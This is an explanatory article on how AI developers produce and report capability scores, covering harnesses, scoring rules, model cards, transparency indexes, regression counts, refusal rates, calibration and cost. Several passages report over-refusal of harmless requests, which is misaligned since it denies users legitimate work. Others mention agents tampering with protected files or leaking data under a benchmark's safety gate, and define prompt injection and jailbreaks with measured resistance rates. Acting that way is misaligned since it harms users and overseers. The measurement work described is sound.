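# What AI developers report in capability evaluations: regressions, refusals, calibration and cost

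## How a capability score is produced and published

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, such as answer chemistry questions or repair faulty software. It does not test what the model tends to do without specific direction, or what its developer permits it to do. Most capability evaluations today concern large language models, which are programs that take in text, and often images, and generate text in reply. When a company releases a new model, it publishes a few scores from these tests, usually beside the scores of an older model or a rival. Customers and governments read those scores as a measure of progress.

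The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, has published a guide for outside testers called *Best Practice*. The guide defines an evaluation as a set of tasks that testers put to a model. Each task is an item, and a benchmark is a fixed set of items with a way of marking the answers. GPQA, for instance, is a benchmark of 448 graduate-level science questions, and a score of 60% on it means that about 269 of the model's replies were counted as correct under the marking method used.

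### What goes into a score

*Understanding AI Benchmarks*, a blog post on how to read launch scores, treats a score as the output of a function, f(model, settings, harness, scoring). Changing any of the four inputs can change the score, even though the name printed beside it stays the same.

A model's name may not be enough to identify what was tested. In November 2026 the US developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Mythos has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and only organisations that Anthropic has verified can use it. The two products could therefore score differently on a biology test despite having the same underlying ability. For this reason the International Network asks testers to record whether safeguards were on or off.

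Settings are the options a tester chooses before the run. Temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each next word. Reasoning effort controls how much reasoning the model generates before it answers; more effort generally raises the score and always costs more. Even at temperature zero, where chance should play no part, the same model can give different answers on different runs because the provider's computers process requests in varying batches.

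The harness is the software that runs the test on the model. It wraps each question in a prompt, sends it to the model and supplies any tools the test allows. It stops the model at a limit on time or tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), and it applies the scoring rule to the output. The term came to AI from software testing, as de Macedo (2026) recounts in *What makes a harness a harness*. Confusingly, it now also means the layer of tools and control code that turns a model into an agent, a system that acts over many steps. Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code is a harness in this second sense. In a test of agents, the agent's harness runs inside the test harness, and the score depends on both model and harness. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) complain in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that usually only the model gets the credit.

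In *Towards Evaluation Engineering*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the benchmark as the "what" of an evaluation and the harness as the "how". Of the 57 harnesses they examined, 13 (22.8%) quantify the uncertainty around a score and only 5 (8.8%) raise an alert when a score drops between runs. They also point out that a fault in a harness may show up only as a slightly different average, whereas an ordinary program that breaks tends to fail a test visibly.

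The scoring rule determines which answers count as correct, and writing one is not trivial even for multiple-choice questions. *HELM Capabilities* (Xu, Mai and Liang, 2025) describes an example from GPQA, whose official prompt tells the model to reply in the form "The correct answer is (insert answer here)". Some models put the sentence in bold, some wrapped it in typesetting commands, and one reply gave the option's value after its letter. The Stanford team rewrote the official code for extracting answers because it did not recognise these variants and would have given no credit for a correct answer in bold.

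Open-ended answers need a judge, and the judge is now often another language model. Xu and colleagues used three such judges and averaged their verdicts, partly because a judge may favour models similar to itself.

The number of attempts matters as well. Under a rule called pass@k, an item counts as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. Under the rule often written pass^k, all k attempts must succeed. Suppose a model has probability p of solving an item on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. Then

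pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

If a model has a 0.6 chance of answering an item correctly on each of three independent attempts, its chance of getting at least one right is 1 − 0.4³ = 0.936, and its chance of getting all three right is 0.6³ = 0.216. The same model can therefore score 94% or 22% on the same item, depending on the scoring rule. The higher figure is useful to someone who can check the answers and discard the wrong ones, and the lower one to someone who needs the model to be right every time.

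### Where scores appear

Most people see a model's scores in its release announcement, the public post that presents the model, usually with a short table. TecAdmin reports that in Anthropic's table for Claude Fable 5.2, the new model scores 69.9% on the benchmark FrontierSWE v2, against 62.3% for the company's earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Announcements do include some losses: in the same table, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads Fable 5.2 on another benchmark by 53.9% to 51.4%. Anthropic also said that Fable 5.2 triggers about 55% fewer safeguard blocks on legitimate requests than the previous version, but customers can't tell from that figure alone how often the blocks occur.

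A system card, which some developers call a model card, describes a model's tests, safeguards and known faults. It is longer than the announcement and is the natural place for details that don't fit there, but far fewer people read it.

Third-party leaderboards rank models from many developers on one set of tests. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* describes a well-known one, run by Artificial Analysis, as an independent scorecard that both Google and Anthropic cite. Artificial Analysis also publishes what each task cost to run and a separate index of factual recall and hallucination (confident invention). Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reported both when Gemini 4 Carbon took first place in the ranking with 59 points, one ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. The model also led the recall and hallucination index with 54 on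 a scale from −100 to +100.

Arena, another leaderboard, asks users to compare anonymous answers and vote. It measures preference, so it is not strictly a capability evaluation. *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of the rankings by the Chinese outlet IT之家, reproduces Arena's table with each model's rating, margin of error, number of votes and price. Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, is rated 1527 ± 10 from 4,255 votes. Two models count as tied if the difference between their ratings is within the margin.

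Finally, researchers publish scores in the paper that introduces a benchmark. This paper usually gives the fullest account of the test items and the scoring rule, but its results cover the models available at the time and quickly become outdated.

Scores on the same test can differ considerably across these places. Xu and colleagues collected published scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge. For one open model, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, they found 51.4% on one outside leaderboard, 55.3% on their own leaderboard, 58.1% in the developer's report and 71.6% on the benchmark's official board. Part of that spread may come from the compressed version of the model that the Stanford team ran. The rankings also differed. Stanford had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o by 72.9% to 71.2%, while the official board had GPT-4o ahead by 74.7% to 70.3%.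 Stanford used a sample of 1,000 questions, so its 1.7-point gap could easily be luck, but a reader who saw only one of the two tables would have concluded that one model was clearly better.

### Model cards and HELM

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every released model come with a record of one or two pages. It suggested nine sections: model details, intended use, relevant factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats. Mitchell and colleagues mainly wanted developers to report results by group. Commercial face-analysis systems had made far more errors on darker-skinned women, and users could not have learned this in advance from the developers' documentation. The paper cited a precedent in medicine, where drugs that companies had tested only on men led to overdoses in women,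 and where the US Food and Drug Administration had required trial results by age, race and gender since 1998. The same argument applies to any slice of a test, meaning any subset of items with something in common, such as a subject or a language, because the average score can rise while the score on one slice falls.

Mitchell and colleagues designed their template with single-purpose models in mind, and their two sample cards describe a smile detector and a filter for toxic comments. A general-purpose model has hundreds of uses and dozens of scores. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) objects that the original template does not tell developers to link each claimed ability to a benchmark, a prompt and a metric. The paper's own example card, for a small Qwen model, lists the metric as "N.A." for six of the eleven benchmarks.

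HELM, from Stanford, addressed the problem from the testers' side. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) tested 30 models on 16 core scenarios and aimed to measure seven things in each scenario: accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is correct, and efficiency concerns the time and computing power it uses. They measured 98 of the 112 possible pairs of scenario and metric. They used the same scenarios for all the metrics so that the others would not be treated as less important than accuracy and so that trade-offs would be visible.

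On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, the more accurate models had worse calibration, but on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, they had better calibration. The calibration of these models therefore could not be inferred from their accuracy. Before HELM, the average model had results on 17.9% of the core scenarios, and the project raised that to 96.0%. Running the evaluations cost $38,001 for commercial models and used about 19,500 GPU hours for open ones.

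A year later, *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023), a narrower successor to HELM, left out calibration because the developers of many newer models no longer disclosed the probabilities needed to compute it. The 2025 leaderboard, HELM Capabilities, ranks models by their mean score over five scenarios. The software went into maintenance mode on June 1, 2026, according to the project's documentation (Stanford CRFM, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*).

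### Headline metrics and floor metrics

A score means little without a baseline, which is the model or result that testers compare it with. In an announcement, the baseline is usually the developer's previous model or a competitor's current one. A headline metric is a score that the developer presents as evidence of progress over that baseline.

A floor metric is a number that must not get worse than a stated limit, even if the headline metric improves. The limit can be a minimum, such as the lowest acceptable accuracy in any language, or a maximum, such as the highest acceptable cost per task (the money spent on running the model on one item, including all attempts and tool calls). AI developers have no settled term for this kind of metric, but other fields do. Companies that test website changes on a share of their visitors track guardrail metrics, such as page load time, so that they don't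 adopt a layout that wins more clicks but makes pages take twice as long to load. Clinical trials have safety endpoints, which track harm to patients separately from whether the drug works. In both cases, people choose the number and its limit before they see the result, which is the main reason these metrics are useful.

Which metric needs a floor, or minimum acceptable score, depends on which one the developer advertises. Meta advertised its model Muse Ember on price, at $0.10 per million input tokens according to PYMNTS, so a buyer would want a minimum accuracy.

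Some tests build the floor into the score. In *Harness-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office-style work for agents, each task consists of modules with weights that add up to one, and the score is

Q = g × (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …),

where x is 1 for a module that passes all its checks and 0 for one that does not. The factor g is 1 if the agent stayed within the safety rules and 0 if it tampered with protected files, disclosed sensitive data or took a prohibited action. In one example, cleaning up sales data, the agent fails only the reporting module, which has a weight of 0.21, and scores 0.79. Had it leaked customer data on the way, it would have scored zero. This makes the floor impossible to buy off with good work elsewhere. The drawback is that, once someone averages Q over many tasks, a low score may mean an incompetent agent or a dangerous one, so the gate failures still need a line of their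 own.

### An invented pair of models

In this invented example, a developer gives an old model and a new one the same 1,000 harmless questions, with the same harness, the same settings and one attempt per question. A refusal means that the model, or a filter in front of it, declined a question on policy grounds, whereas an abstention means that the model declined because it did not know the answer.

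| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 700 | 760 |
| Wrong | 250 | 140 |
| Refused | 50 | 100 |
| Right on the same questions as the other model | 640 | 640 |
| Right where the other model is not | 60 | 120 |
| Questions that neither model gets right | 180 | 180 |
| Cost of the whole run | $100 | $250 |

The scoring rule gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. An announcement would say "70% to 76%". That is true, and it leaves out the following:

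- The new model fails on 60 questions that the old one got right. Someone whose work consists of questions like those has received a worse product.
- Refusals went from 50 to 100, on questions that gave no reason to refuse.
- Wrong answers fell from 250 to 140. This omission hides something in the new model's favour, since the score treats a wrong answer and a refusal as equally worthless.
- Nobody can tell how confident either model was, or whether its confidence was any guide to which answers to trust. The table does not record that either.
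- The run cost $250 instead of $100.

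## What developers publish and what they leave out

Real announcements are harder to judge than the invented "70% to 76%" example because they contain many scores, and each developer chooses which ones to include each time. Researchers have recently counted what developers publish. Some read release announcements, some scored companies on everything they had made public, and some checked whether individual results were reported with the settings used to produce them.

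### Benchmarks in release announcements

In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) argue that AI companies' press releases and blog posts now establish the state of the art, as peer-reviewed papers once did. They examined the announcements of 139 models released in 2025 by 11 developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. They recorded by hand every benchmark named in the announcements and published the results as a dataset, Benchmarking-Cultures-25.

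Of the 231 benchmarks in the dataset, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) appeared with only one model. The most popular benchmark, AIME 2025, is a mathematics contest for American secondary-school students and featured in 46.8% of the announcements. The fifteenth most popular, another mathematics contest, featured in 16.0%. Developers announced 27 of the 139 models without naming any benchmark. A customer comparing two new models may well find no benchmark for which both developers published a score.

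Some of this fragmentation has innocent explanations. The study covers models that generate images, audio and video as well as text, and readers wouldn't expect a mathematics score for a video generator. Also, 28.1% of the benchmarks came out in 2025, and one released in November had little chance of appearing in a second announcement before the count ended. Both factors raise the share of benchmarks with a single user.

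The labels developers give benchmarks are harder to excuse. LiveCodeBench describes itself as a test of coding, but Baack and colleagues found that only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as one. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have sometimes listed it under reasoning, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence" between releases. These headings change what readers think a model is good at.

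Developers also write more of the tests themselves. In 36 cases, a developer reported its own model's score on a benchmark it had wholly or partly created. More than half of those benchmarks date from 2025, and OpenAI alone highlighted ten of its own. This isn't wrong in itself, since a developer may know better than anyone which abilities its customers need, but it lets the same company choose what to test and whether to publish the results.

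Criticism of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions, seems to have had little effect on its use. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that peer-reviewed papers contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. More than 60% of the year's mentions of the exam in announcements came after that report, when about half the year remained, so developers went on citing it at least as often as before.

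None of the 231 benchmarks tests safety, bias or resistance to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document or web page to hijack the model. Developers usually publish such results in system cards, which Baack and colleagues deliberately left out. Their figures therefore describe what developers advertise and are not evidence that a developer withheld anything. The researchers also recorded only benchmarks, so they did not count the announcements that stated a refusal rate or a cost per task.

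### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

System cards count in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual assessment that began in 2023. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that other products build on. For the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) asked 100 yes-or-no questions about what 13 companies disclose, from the sources of their training data to their terms of use. A disclosure earns a point wherever the company makes it, including in a model card, on a website or in a report to a regulator. Companies can also answer the questions in their own report, which the index team publishes.

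Of the 13 companies, 12 had tested their flagship model's capabilities before release and published results with it. The exception was Midjourney, which makes an image generator. Only AI21 Labs and IBM had released the code and prompts that an outsider would need to repeat the tests. No company had disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with the training data. Overlap matters because a model may have memorised the answers to questions it saw in training.

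Developers are less likely to publish unflattering results. Four companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published the results of risk tests they ran before release. All but AI21 Labs also published measurements of how well their safeguards work. Wan and colleagues suggest that this is because good capability scores help sell a model, whereas a published risk could help someone who wants to sue.

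The average score on the index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Only some companies became much more secretive in that last year. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its 2024 model but did not do so in 2025. About half of the companies described the stages of their model's training, fewer than before.

But the index team had also rewritten the test. Of the 100 questions, 9 stayed the same, 36 were adapted from old ones and 55 were new. Several questions became stricter. In 2024 a company could earn a point by describing its model's capabilities as loosely as "text generation", while in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for in the later stages of training. A company that claimed its evaluation was reproducible now needed public code and prompts. A few requirements became easier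 to meet, such as naming the five largest data sources instead of all of them.

The list of companies changed too. Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI were new, and xAI tied with Midjourney for the lowest score, 14. In 2024, 14 companies submitted their own reports, which made new information public on an average of 16.6 questions per company. In 2025 only 7 submitted reports, and the team compiled the other 6 from public sources.

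A better way to look for real change is to compare each company with itself. Wan and colleagues list six companies whose scores fell between 2024 and 2025:

| Company | Change in score | Sent its own report in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | −2 | Yes |
| Anthropic | −5 | No |
| Google | −6 | Yes |
| OpenAI | −14 | Yes |
| Meta | −29 | Yes |
| Mistral | −37 | No |

The arrival of new companies cannot explain any of these falls. A missing report might explain part of Mistral's, but not Meta's or OpenAI's, since both companies sent one. The remaining possible explanation is the new questions, but they were the same for every company, and Amazon lost only 2 points while IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. The new questions may have happened to cover areas where Meta was weak. Still, its loss of 29 points against Amazon's 2 suggests that Meta really had become less open, and is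 stronger evidence of secrecy than the fall in the average. A developer that compares its new model with an old one on a revised benchmark has the same difficulty separating a real change from the effect of new questions.

### Settings behind the scores

The index treats a company's capability evaluations as a whole, while *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examines individual results. The researchers ran no tests themselves and drew mainly on Every Eval Ever, a community repository that stores evaluation results in a common format. Its records come from the output of harnesses such as HELM, from scraped leaderboards and from volunteers. The team added benchmark descriptions that a language model had drafted from published material, and model details from public catalogues. They then merged variant names, such as "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4". On June 4, 2026, the corpus held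 101,955 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. English-language benchmarks and the most advanced models are overrepresented.

For each combination of model, benchmark and metric, the team checked whether the record contained the most basic settings that someone would need to rerun the test. An ordinary test has two such fields, the temperature and the maximum number of tokens that the model may generate. A test of an agent also needs the harness, the plan of the run and its limits. For an ordinary test the check amounts to

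G = 1 − t × m,

where t is 1 if the record gives the temperature and 0 if it does not, and m works the same way for the token limit. A result gets a warning flag when G is 1, so one missing field is enough. The invented pair would get the flag on both scores. Both models ran with "the same settings", but nobody wrote down what the settings were.

The check flagged 48,698 of 50,461 combinations (96.5%). No record of an agent test gave the plan and limits of the run. The check is also lenient, since a record can pass without the random seed, the hardware or the wording of the prompt, any of which may affect the score.

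The corpus contained results from both the developer and a third party for 180 model-benchmark pairs. For these pairs, third parties filled in an average of 16.6% of the basic fields, while developers filled in 0.0%.

In Reuel and colleagues' corpus, only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark, so a reader who can't rerun a test usually has no second result to compare. Developers were most often the only source for tests of agents (15.1%) and rarely the only source for safety tests (0.8%).

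When more than one organisation scores the same model by the same metric, the results often disagree. The team found 181 such cases, and in 94 of them (51.9%) the scores differed by more than 5% of the metric's range. On a scale from 0 to 100 that is five points, nearly the whole gain in the invented announcement. The share is far lower, at 7.2%, among all pairs with more than one reporter, presumably because many of those pairs have no metric in common.

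One site gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 84.7% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and another gave it 98.9%. Different settings may explain that gap, but others may be clerical. The corpus has two scores for Meta's Llama 3.2 on the exam MMLU-Pro, 20.9% and 61.8%. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so merging the names could have combined a small model with a large one. Chance also contributes to the gaps, and the 5% threshold doesn't account for it. AIME 2025 has only 30 questions, so two lucky answers are enough to exceed the threshold.

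These figures are already out of date. In August 2026, *Evaluation Cards for Model Developers*, a guide from the EvalEval Coalition, the research network behind the project, still put the share of scores with complete settings at about 3%, in line with the June audit. By November 11, 2026, the coalition's website reported that 78% of results lacked at least one setting, out of 134,652 combinations, and put disagreement between parties at 21%.

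A few well-documented batches from outside testers could explain the drop from 96.5% to 78% in the share of combinations without complete settings, even if reporting did not improve generally. If the older records didn't change, about a third of the roughly 84,000 new combinations must have arrived with complete settings. The definition may also have changed, since the website counts only the settings that apply to a given test. Either way, the drop is weak evidence about developers, who account for only 8% of the combinations.

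### What a missing field proves

The EvalEval Coalition tells developers that it treats an undisclosed detail as "a claim deliberately not made". This is a sensible rule for readers deciding how far to trust a score, but an omission alone doesn't show that a particular developer left the detail out on purpose.

A temperature field in the repository can be empty because the developer never published the temperature, or because the developer put it in a footnote to the system card and nobody copied it over. The provider may also have fixed the temperature for that model, which leaves the tester nothing to report. Reuel and colleagues warn that the repository is incomplete and that results outside it probably differ from those inside.

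The same problem affects their comparison of developers with third parties. A harness normally records its settings automatically, whereas the tables in release announcements rarely list temperature. Some of the gap between 0.0% and 16.6% may therefore come from how each result entered the corpus. Probably not all of it does, because the Transparency Index found that only two of 13 companies had public code and prompts.

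The index also shows roughly how much a careful search can miss. For the six companies that sent no report, Wan and colleagues had their own team and an AI agent search separately for the same information. Of the 100 questions per company, the agent found relevant material that the humans had missed on 8 to 17, and the humans found material that the agent had missed on 4 to 16. The team then sent every company its draft scores and invited corrections, and the average score rose by 9.71 points. Companies had cleared up misunderstandings and added information, so not all of the increase came from oversights. Even so, a finding of "not disclosed" based on a single search will sometimes be wrong.

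If a field is empty, a person with only that record cannot repeat the test as the tester ran it, whether the fault lies with the developer, the repository or the program that copied the table. The empty field does not prove that the score is wrong or that the developer had something to hide. An omission can mislead readers even when nobody intended it to, but showing that the developer hid something would require evidence that it had the missing value and chose to withhold it.

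Complete documentation does not prove that a test is good, because a developer could document every setting of a test that measures nothing useful. Reuel and colleagues worry that developers will present complete documentation as evidence of a rigorous evaluation.

### The missing numbers in recent releases

Settings let a reader check a score, but they do not show where the model got worse, how often it refused or what the run cost. The transparency index hardly covers these either. Judging by the published definitions of its 100 questions, none is about regressions against the previous model, the rate at which a model refuses harmless requests, or calibration error, so a company could score 100 out of 100 without publishing any of the three.

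Developers publish some unflattering results. *GPT 5.5*, by the blogger thezvi, reviews the system card for a model that OpenAI released in April 2026 and has since replaced. According to the review, the card showed that the model was slightly worse than GPT-5.4 Thinking at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. It also showed a rise in overconfident answers on requests that resembled real use. OpenAI thought false positives in its own measurement might explain the rise and planned to look into it.

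Developers differ in how much of this they publish. thezvi found the GPT-5.5 card thin beside Anthropic's recent ones and wanted every developer to run all the tests that any of them runs, which would also make their results comparable. In June, thezvi wrote in *GPT-5.6* that OpenAI's card again lacked much of what Anthropic's cards contain. This is one commentator's judgement, and it concerns the breadth of the cards more than any particular number.

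Cost is the exception, because developers can advertise a low price. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*, an announcement of September 22, 2026, has a section on prices before those on factuality, coding and computer use. A week later, OpenAI introduced GPT-6.1 Sol as having "near-Astra intelligence" at one-fifth of the price per token of GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time. But the cost of a task also depends on how many tokens the model uses. If GPT-6.1 Sol needed five times as many as Astra, the customer would save nothing.

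The table below lists each number with the closest question in the index and an example from 2026. The blocking figure for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from Anthropic's announcement, as reported by TecAdmin.

| Number | Nearest question in the 2025 index (companies that met it, out of 13) | Example from 2026 | Where it stands | What the figure does not give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regressions | Is there a change log? (13) | GPT-5.5 slightly worse than GPT-5.4 Thinking at resisting jailbreaks | System card | Tasks that the old model could do and the new one can't |
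| Refusals of harmless requests | Has the developer published the effect of its safeguards? (3) | Claude Fable 5.2 has about 55% fewer blocks on legitimate requests | Announcement | The share of legitimate requests that it still blocks |
| Vetoes | Has the developer published the effect of its safeguards? (3) | GPT-5.5 at 94% on a general test of asking for confirmation | System card | How often the person then says no |
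| Calibration error | None | GPT-5.5 gives more overconfident answers | System card | The gap between stated confidence and accuracy |
| Cost per task | Are the computing power and time for a specified task public? (2) | GPT-6.1 Sol at one-fifth of GPT-6 Astra's token price | Announcement | The number of tokens a task takes |

The examples come from different models, so the table can't be used to rank developers. It also isn't evidence against companies missing from it, such as Google or the makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each example shows only that a developer could measure something close to the number in question and was willing to publish it.

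In every row, the developer has published a related figure instead of the one a customer would need. The Fable figure is the clearest case. Suppose the previous version had blocked 100 of the 1,000 harmless questions in the invented test. A 55% fall would leave 45 blocked, which is still a nuisance. If the previous version had blocked only 20, the same fall would leave 9, and few customers would notice. Anthropic must have had both rates to calculate the percentage, so it could have published them without further testing.

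## Regressions: what a new model loses against the old one

In the hypothetical test, the new model correctly answered 120 questions that the old one got wrong, but missed 60 that the old one got right. The net gain is (120 − 60) / 1,000, or 6 percentage points. The developer would report the same gain if the new model had correctly answered 60 more questions and lost none.

The 60 losses are 6% of all 1,000 questions, but 8.6% of the 700 that the old model answered correctly. The 6% is easier to compare with the net gain because both are shares of all 1,000 questions. An existing customer needs the 8.6%, which is the chance that something the old model did correctly no longer works. The gap between the two rates is wider when the old model had fewer correct answers. If it had been right on only 300 questions, 60 losses would still be 6% of the test, but 20% of the old model's correct answers.

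The losses include any question the new model refused, so some may come from a change in policy rather than ability.

### Paired comparison

Both models answered the same questions, so a tester can compare them question by question. Give each question +1 if the new model gained it, −1 if the new model lost it, and 0 if both models were right or both failed. With b gains and c losses among n questions, the average of these values is (b − c)/n, which is the net change. The average of their squares is (b + c)/n, because +1 and −1 both square to 1. The variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average. Dividing the variance by n and taking the square root gives the standard error, which is the typical size of the error that chance introduces into the net change:

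SE = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

For the invented pair, the standard error is √(180 − 3.6) / 1,000, or 1.3 points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the result, so it runs from 3.4 to 8.6 points.

A tester who treated the runs as independent would calculate a standard error of √(0.70 × 0.30 / 1,000 + 0.76 × 0.24 / 1,000), or 2.0 points, which would widen the interval to between 2.1 and 9.9. The paired standard error is smaller because a question that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other. The two models had the same result on 820 of the 1,000 questions, and those questions add nothing to the measured difference. Without pairing, the tester would need about 2,200 questions for each model to reach the same precision.

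The formula needs b and c, which can't be calculated from the two totals alone. Scores of 700 and 760 are consistent with any number of losses from 0 to 240. With 240 losses, the new model would have failed about a third of the questions the old one got right, and offset them with 300 gains. Finding the actual number of losses requires item-level results, which record how each model did on each question.

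Developers can report item-level results in little space. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) has a table showing whether each model passed or failed 15 simulated network attacks, where a pass means at least one success in 16 trials. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12, GPT-5.4 Thinking passed 11 and GPT-5.5 passed 14. The table shows that GPT-5.4 Thinking failed a scenario called Firewall Evasion, which GPT-5.3-Codex had passed, and passed no new ones. GPT-5.5 passed Firewall Evasion and two scenarios that both earlier models had failed.

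### Losses in one subject

Suppose that 100 of the invented questions are medical. The old model got 80 of them right and the new one gets 68.

| | All questions | Medical | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |
| Old model right | 700 | 80 | 620 |
| New model right | 760 | 68 | 692 |
| Gained | 120 | 3 | 117 |
| Lost | 60 | 15 | 45 |
| Net change in points | +6 | −12 | +8 |
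| Lost, as a share of what the old model had right | 8.6% | 18.8% | 7.3% |

The same formula gives the medical result a standard error of √(18 − 1.44) / 100, or 4.1 points, and an interval from about −20 to −4. The interval is wide because the slice is small, but it excludes zero. A clinic that upgraded because of the announced six-point gain would get a model that fails nearly one in five of the medical questions the old one answered correctly.

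The medical result is much stronger evidence if the tester chose to examine medicine before seeing any scores. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 3, in either direction, would turn up in about one subject in 130. Someone who searched 20 subjects for such a split would therefore have about a one in seven chance of finding one, even if the model had not really changed.

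### A recount of real answers

Published counts of gains and losses are uncommon. *Agent Calibration under Deployment Change* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives one for an agent whose underlying model had been replaced. ("Calibration" here means checking that an agent still meets its requirements after a change, and does not refer to a model's confidence.) The old and new agents each labelled the intent of the same 100 items. The old agent got 75 right and the new one 79. Both were right on 72 and both were wrong on 18, so the new agent gained seven correct labels and lost three. The loss rate is 3% of all items, or 4% of those the old agent had right, and Liu and colleagues ask testers to state which denominator they use.

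The recount is weak evidence about the two models. Liu and colleagues recounted labels supplied to them, without checking that the reference answers were correct or that the models were the ones named in the records. They also warn that a change of model can coincide with changes in prompts, tools or routing, any of which could produce the same pattern. By the formula, the four-point gain has a standard error of 3.1 points, so it may be due to chance. Liu and colleagues claim only that a total can rise while some correct answers are lost in real records, and the recount does show this.

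In the records from a set of financial questions, however, the replacement model lost more answers than it gained. It lost 17 and gained 12 over 300 attempts at 100 questions, and lost seven and gained three in a smaller run of 100 attempts.

### Chance and the choice of questions

Some apparent losses would occur even if nobody had changed the model. If a model has an even chance of answering a question correctly each time, a quarter of the time it will succeed on one run and fail on the next. Liu and colleagues cite a comparison by Liu and Han of seven models in three coding harnesses. On hard tasks, the median share of results that flipped between pass and fail was 13%, both when the testers reran the same setup and when they changed the harness.

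At that 13% rate, rerunning the old model in the invented example would change about 130 of its 1,000 results. About 65 of those changes would look like losses, more than the 60 attributed to the new model. Hard coding tasks are probably less stable than exam questions, so 13% may be too high for this test, but the tester can find out only by running the old model twice. In the medical test, thirteen chance flips in 100 questions would usually split into six or seven losses and about as many gains, whereas the new model lost 15 and gained 3. Chance seldom produces such an imbalance, though it could explain any single lost answer.

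Even a stable result may not apply to other questions. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all similar questions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published this as report AI 800-3, which uses results from 22 models on three benchmarks.

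If both invented models gave the same replies every time, the change in benchmark accuracy would be exactly six points. The change in generalized accuracy would still be uncertain, because another 1,000 questions might have suited the old model better. The paired standard error formula estimates this uncertainty. Generalized accuracy is also what matters to a clinic, since it will not be asking its model those 100 questions. But the formula assumes that the test questions are a fair sample of the clinic's own, which no calculation on the test results can prove.

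NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, charts scores on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of the GPQA science questions. Some pairs of models in the chart differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In such a case, a developer can fairly claim that the new model did better on the test, but not yet that it is better at graduate-level science.

Keller and colleagues also show how to separate the two sources of variation with a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two sets of reasoning tasks, one about small tables of data on penguins and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. The models' results on any given question were more consistent for the penguin tables, so a rerun should produce fewer false losses there.

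### The GPT-5.5 system card

OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 compares it with GPT-5.4 Thinking on dozens of measures, and the new model does worse on a good number of them. Most of these measures concern safety, where a higher score means fewer bad responses. These are some of the larger falls:

| Test | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.5 | OpenAI's comment on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding disallowed extremist content | 100% | 92.5% | Most falls in this group of tests are not statistically significant |
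| Avoiding disallowed hateful content | 94.3% | 86.8% | The cause was translation requests that broke no policy |
| Avoiding disallowed self-harm content in long simulated conversations | 97.7% | 93.7% | None |
| Resisting prompt injection through connected services | 99.8% | 96.3% | None |
| Picking out the protein that binds to a target | 3.46% | 0.4% | The model has minimal ability at this task |

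The extremism and hate tests are two of nine categories of difficult conversations, and GPT-5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, in six of them. OpenAI describes the two models as on par and says most of the falls are not statistically significant, but it doesn't identify the exceptions or give the number of conversations. Whether the fall on extremism is significant depends on that number. GPT-5.4 Thinking had a perfect score in that category, so every GPT-5.5 failure is a loss and no gains can offset it. With 40 conversations, the fall would mean three failures and a paired interval of about −16 to +1 points. With 400, it would mean 30 failures and an interval of about −10 to −5 points.

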